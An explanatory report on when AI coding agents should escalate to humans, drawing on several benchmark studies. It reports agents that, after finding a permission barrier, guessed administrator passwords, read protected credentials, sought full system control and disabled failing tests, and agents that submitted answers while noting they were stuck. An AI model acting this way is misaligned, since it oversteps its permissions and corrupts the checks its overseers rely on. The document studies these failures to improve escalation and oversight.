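One person often handles tasks from many agents, and giving the agents more tries reduces that person's workload only up to a point. Of every 100 tasks in the example, 45 reach the human if the agent escalates after three failures and 39 if it escalates after four. The number never falls below 30, because the agent cannot solve 30 of the tasks however many times it tries. A person with time for only 20 needs a rule for choosing which tasks to drop.

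### Why the agent is stuck

The calculation assumes that the agent has run short of ideas and might still find a good one. Agents also get stuck because they lack a fact or a permission, because the specification is ambiguous or contradicts itself, or because the check is unreliable. Further tries don't solve any of these problems:

| Reason | Example from the median task | What further tries do | What the human can supply |
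|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information or permission | The task does not say what to return for an empty list | The agent guesses, and no test contradicts it | The missing value |
| Ambiguous or contradictory specification | The task asks for an item from the list, but a test expects 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] | The agent satisfies one requirement and breaks the other | A decision |
| Unreliable check | The tests contain only three-element lists | The loop stops at a wrong program that passes | Better tests, or a review |
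| Exhausted ideas | Several different programs have each failed a test | The agent may find a new approach | A hint, or a full takeover |

An agent that lacks a permission has no reason to wait for three failures before asking for help, since one refused command can be enough to reveal the problem. The human may also only need to answer a question rather than take over the task. Suppose an answer costs $3 of the human's time and gives the agent's next try a 0.8 chance of success, with a full takeover if that try fails. Asking is then worth 0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $7 − $5 = $12.40, compared with $7 for handing over the whole task.

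### Agents that carry on after the evidence is in

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (*Knowing When to Stop*, 2026) measured whether coding agents escalate when only outside help can restore progress. They took 102 solvable repair tasks and interfered with the agent's environment in 12 ways. Six of these were persistent barriers that the agent had no legitimate way to remove, such as a source folder it could not write to. For each barrier, they defined in advance what would count as sufficient evidence of it. For the locked folder, this was a denied edit followed by either a check of who owned the files or a refused attempt to change their permissions. Eight models had up to 80 steps per run, and the full experiment, ImpasseBench, covers 19,371 runs.

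The agents nearly always found the evidence. In 98.6% of the runs with a persistent barrier, they had seen enough to know that they needed help, after an average of 7.5 steps. Most then kept going, although they could have ended the run honestly by submitting their work as unverified. In a second set of runs, the researchers added a tool for escalating to a human and instructions on when to use it:

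| Runs with a persistent barrier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Ended within ten steps of sufficient evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Reached the run's limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Made an unsafe request after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing an administrator's password, reading protected credentials and disabling tests. Under a persistent barrier, every unsafe request that the researchers detected came after the agent had sufficient evidence. Without the tool, Gemini 3.5 Flash made such requests in 18.0% of these runs. In one run, it learned by the fifth step that it could not write to the folder. It then tried to gain full control of the system and disabled the failing test before it ran out of steps. The risk of damage rose here once the ordinary fixes had failed, whereas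 it was the same for every try in the dollar example. This is another reason to escalate early.

The experiment introduced the tool and the instructions together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Their combined effect varied greatly by model. The share of runs that reached the limit fell by 73.3 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never reached it even without the tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B escalated in only 19.7% of the runs in which it should have.

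Needless escalation was rare. Some tasks had a temporary fault that cleared after two failed calls. Ten runs escalated without waiting for it to clear or changing any code, and all ten failed. Nine were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7% with the tool. However, the faults in this experiment were mostly easy to recognise, because a command failed and the error message gave the reason.

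### Agents that do not notice what is missing

A gap in the specification produces no error message. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) studied such gaps by removing or obscuring three to five facts in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database-query tasks. Of the gaps, 42% were missing values, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. The researchers kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without the missing facts.

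The agent could put questions to a simulated human, a language model with a list of the gaps. If a question concerned one of them, the model returned the answer. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". Each agent had three attempts per task:

| Task type and model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
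| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
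| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The solve rates understate how well the agents ask questions, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If an agent had a 61.2% chance of resolving each gap, independent of the others, it would resolve all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is the fairer measure, but it was still below 40% for every model on the software tasks.

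The benchmark classed between 43% and 74% of the questions as needless. That probably overstates the problem, since the simulated human rejects any question that isn't about a gap on its list, even one a real colleague would find reasonable.

Asking everything at the start would not have worked, because many gaps become visible only once the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

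The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing and built confident solutions on wrong assumptions. Claude was more likely to detect it, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classified as problems of alignment with the task, its reasoning included statements that it was stuck, and it submitted an answer anyway.

Most of the detectors described earlier would miss an agent that guesses, since it does not repeat itself and its score does not level off. Its own tests may also pass because they contain the same guess. Software can remind an agent of a refused command, but only the agent can notice that "overcrowded" has no definition in the database.

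Training can improve this. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. Leaving the final reward aside, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The trained model found more gaps, asked fewer needless questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. Each test set had only 30 tasks.

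### Forecasts of success and cost

An agent that applied the escalation threshold itself would have to estimate its chance of success and the cost of another try. The models tested in *BAGEN* stayed too optimistic about whether they could finish. Models also forecast cost poorly. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), frontier models predicted their own token use on coding tasks. Their predictions were systematically too low, and the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. Human experts' ratings of task difficulty also matched actual token use only weakly.

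Underestimating the cost leads an agent to escalate too late. If a try in the dollar example costs $3, the agent should escalate after two failures, but an agent that expects it to cost $2 will wait for a third.

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* likewise reports that models judged poorly when their work justified more spending, and concludes that a separate system should control spending. Ramp has an interest in that conclusion because it sells software for managing company spending, but the other results are consistent with it. Forecasts from outside the agent look more promising. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a cheap probe could predict the cost of a new task, and careful descriptions substantially reduced token use on some tasks.

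### Software that steps in when a run is stuck

Microsoft Research's *Helping AI coding agents work smarter, for less* (2026) introduces TokenEconomizer, an open-source plugin that uses past sessions to cut the cost of coding agents. One of its three parts deals with stuck runs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *TokenEconomizer* that it doesn't simply react to repeated errors because successful runs often have them too. In the 60 runs they examined, 36 of the 50 successes repeated an earlier error message, as did 9 of the 10 failures.

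A simple rule therefore only flags runs that may be stuck. It checks for repeated errors, many errors close together, and runs longer than 1.25 times the 90th percentile of the number of turns in earlier successful runs from the same project. When the rule flags a run, a language model reads a summary of the recent actions and judges whether the agent is stuck or still making progress. If the model is confident that the agent is stuck, the software names the repetitive pattern and suggests a different approach. If the pattern returns and the model makes the same judgment, the software ends the run. A separate rule ends extremely long runs that have many errors and edits, regardless of the model's judgment.

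In one run on the documentation tool Sphinx, Claude Opus 4.8 had edited the same file 11 times in 18 turns without running a test. After the suggestion, it read and ran the existing tests and finished in 31 turns, compared with 42 for the same task without TokenEconomizer.

No human was available to help during the benchmark runs. In ordinary use, the second verdict would be a natural time to alert the developer, because the agent has already had a chance to recover and the software has a summary of what went wrong. Such alerts would be infrequent. When Li and colleagues used this part of the system alone on 277 tasks, it ended about 8 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and 10 with Opus 4.8, or roughly one in 30. About 70 tasks fail in a typical set of runs, so most failures would produce no alert.

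This part alone reduced costs by 7.1% for Sonnet 5 and 5.4% for Opus 4.8. The solve rate rose from 74.7% to 76.2% for Sonnet 5 and fell from 74.0% to 72.6% for Opus 4.8. These changes are small and in opposite directions, so neither is strong evidence of an effect on the solve rate. The learned limit relied on the benchmark's grading to identify successful runs, so a developer would need another signal, such as whether someone accepted the change.

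TokenEconomizer also saves tokens by removing tools that the agent hasn't used for three tasks or that a model judges irrelevant. On a series of Django tasks, it removed Claude Code's tool for asking the user a question, which was reasonable because no user was present. In ordinary use, an agent that hasn't asked for help recently could lose this tool until the software restores the full set, which it does every five tasks. A developer who wants the agent to escalate should exempt the tool from removal.

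Chen and colleagues built a monitor to encourage escalation by Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely escalated on its own. When a run contained enough evidence of a barrier, the monitor reminded the model to review what it could still do and offered a partly completed request for help. On 102 new tasks, the share of blocked runs that escalated rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, so more than half still did not escalate. After each valid escalation, a script removed the barrier and the agent continued from its saved work. The share of blocked tasks it eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%, while its results on unblocked tasks hardly changed.

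### More budget or a stronger model

A system can also respond to failure by giving the agent more resources. *TraceGate*, by Schuler, Mate and colleagues, describes a controller that decides before each repair attempt what information about the crash to show the model and whether to increase the token budget. It learns from the results which choices work in which situations. If a failure repeats an earlier one and there is no new information to show, the controller skips the attempt.

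The researchers tested TraceGate with three sizes of Qwen3.5 and five existing repair methods. Each method first had two attempts at every task, and TraceGate then solved an average of 20.5% of the tasks left unsolved. Larger budgets do not seem to explain these successes. For the largest model, decisions to keep the budget unchanged were overrepresented among the successful repairs, and for the middle one the choice made no difference. The controller may have raised the budget mainly on harder tasks, so this does not prove that extra budget is useless.

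Some of the gain may come simply from running the agent again. When Schuler and colleagues repeated one configuration, it solved about 82% of tasks each time, but 5.7% of tasks went from unsolved to solved between runs. If the 5.7% is a share of all tasks, it is almost a third of the unsolved ones.

Using a larger model helped more than making a second attempt. Moving from the 4-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion one raised the number of solved tasks by 10.6%, and moving to the 35-billion one raised it by another 9.8%. Second attempts contributed only about 8% of the solved tasks. Both increases in model size also reduced token use, although each token from a larger model costs more.

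This suggests trying a stronger model between the first agent and a human. Suppose the stronger model costs $5 per task and solves 60% of those the first agent hands over, and a human takes the rest. Passing a task to this model is worth 0.6 × $20 + 0.4 × $7 − $5 = $9.80, compared with $7 for passing it straight to the human. The first agent's threshold rises to 2/10.2, or 0.196, so it should hand over after two failures instead of three. The stronger model is worth including if it solves more than 5/13 (about 38%) of these tasks.

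A stronger model is most useful when the first agent has no new approaches to try. It may be better at noticing a contradiction in the specification, but it cannot grant itself a missing permission or determine which of two conflicting requirements the user prefers. In those last two cases, sending the run to a stronger model first would waste an attempt and delay the question to the human.

### What a handover should contain

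The recipient needs the best candidate so far, the distinct approaches the agent has tried, the evidence against each, and the question to answer. For the median function with contradictory requirements, a complete handover could be this short:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Best candidate | The version that sorts the list and returns `s[n // 2]`. It passes two of three tests. |
| Approaches tried | Returning the middle item of the sorted list. Returning the mean of two items for every length. |
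| Evidence against each | The first returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], where the test expects 2.5. The second returns 1.5 for [1, 2, 3], where the test expects 2. |
| Question | The task asks for an item from the list, but 2.5 is not in the list. Is the task or the test right? |

Ten rewordings of the same program count as one approach in the handover, since listing them separately would make the search look broader than it was. Grouping candidates by the tests they fail would reveal these duplicates. Most of the handover's other content already exists if the software keeps the records that a tabu list needs. The agent's theory about the cause of the failure belongs in the handover too, but it needs to be labeled as a theory because a wrong diagnosis could mislead the next person as it misleads a restarted agent.

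Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 requests for help from their experiment without knowing which model had written each one. It judged 74.1% sufficient for the recipient to act on and the rest partly sufficient. Almost every request fully described the barrier, the help the agent needed and how to tell when work could resume. But 35.7% incompletely described the agent's own progress, such as which edits it had made and whether it had tested them, and this explained nearly all of the lower ratings.

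Models that frequently asked for help did not always make sufficient requests. Kimi K2.5 asked for help in 82.0% of the runs with a persistent barrier, but only 52.7% of its requests were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely asked, but 86.9% of its requests were sufficient.

These ratings have weaknesses. The judge was given only the task and the request, so it could not check whether the request's account was true. It was also one of the eight models in the experiment, and its own requests received the highest score, 92.1%. They may have been better, or the judge may have favored its own style. No human tried to continue the work from a request. In the experiment with the monitor, a script removed the barrier regardless of how well the agent had described it.

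A better handover also means the agent should escalate sooner. If it saves the human enough time to cut the cost of a takeover from $12 to $8, escalation is worth $11 and the threshold rises to 2/9, or 0.222. The agent should then escalate after two failures instead of three.

### Alerts that nobody reads

The main objection to frequent escalation is that people stop paying attention, so needless requests make the necessary ones less valuable too. If the human in the dollar example overlooked half of the requests, an escalation would be worth $3.50 on average instead of $7, and the agent should make a fourth try before asking.

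An automatic detector could produce many needless requests for help. If every alarm from the FailFast monitor went to a person, about one in four at the strictest setting would interrupt work that needed no help, rising to about two in five at the loosest.

The benchmarks cannot show how people would react to an agent's requests for help. The simulated human in HiL-Bench answers just as readily however many questions the agent asks, and the script in ImpasseBench detects every request. However, HiL-Bench penalises excessive questions in its main score, which combines the share of gaps resolved with the share of relevant questions. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps scores 14.5%.

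Sending the agent a suggestion before alerting anyone, as in TokenEconomizer, spares people some false alarms. An agent with several parts of a task left can also collect its less urgent questions while it works on another part, and interrupt immediately only when it can't continue or is about to do something irreversible. Whoever runs the system can record how many requests led the human to change or supply something. If one kind of request almost never leads to either, the agent should need stronger evidence before sending another of that kind.
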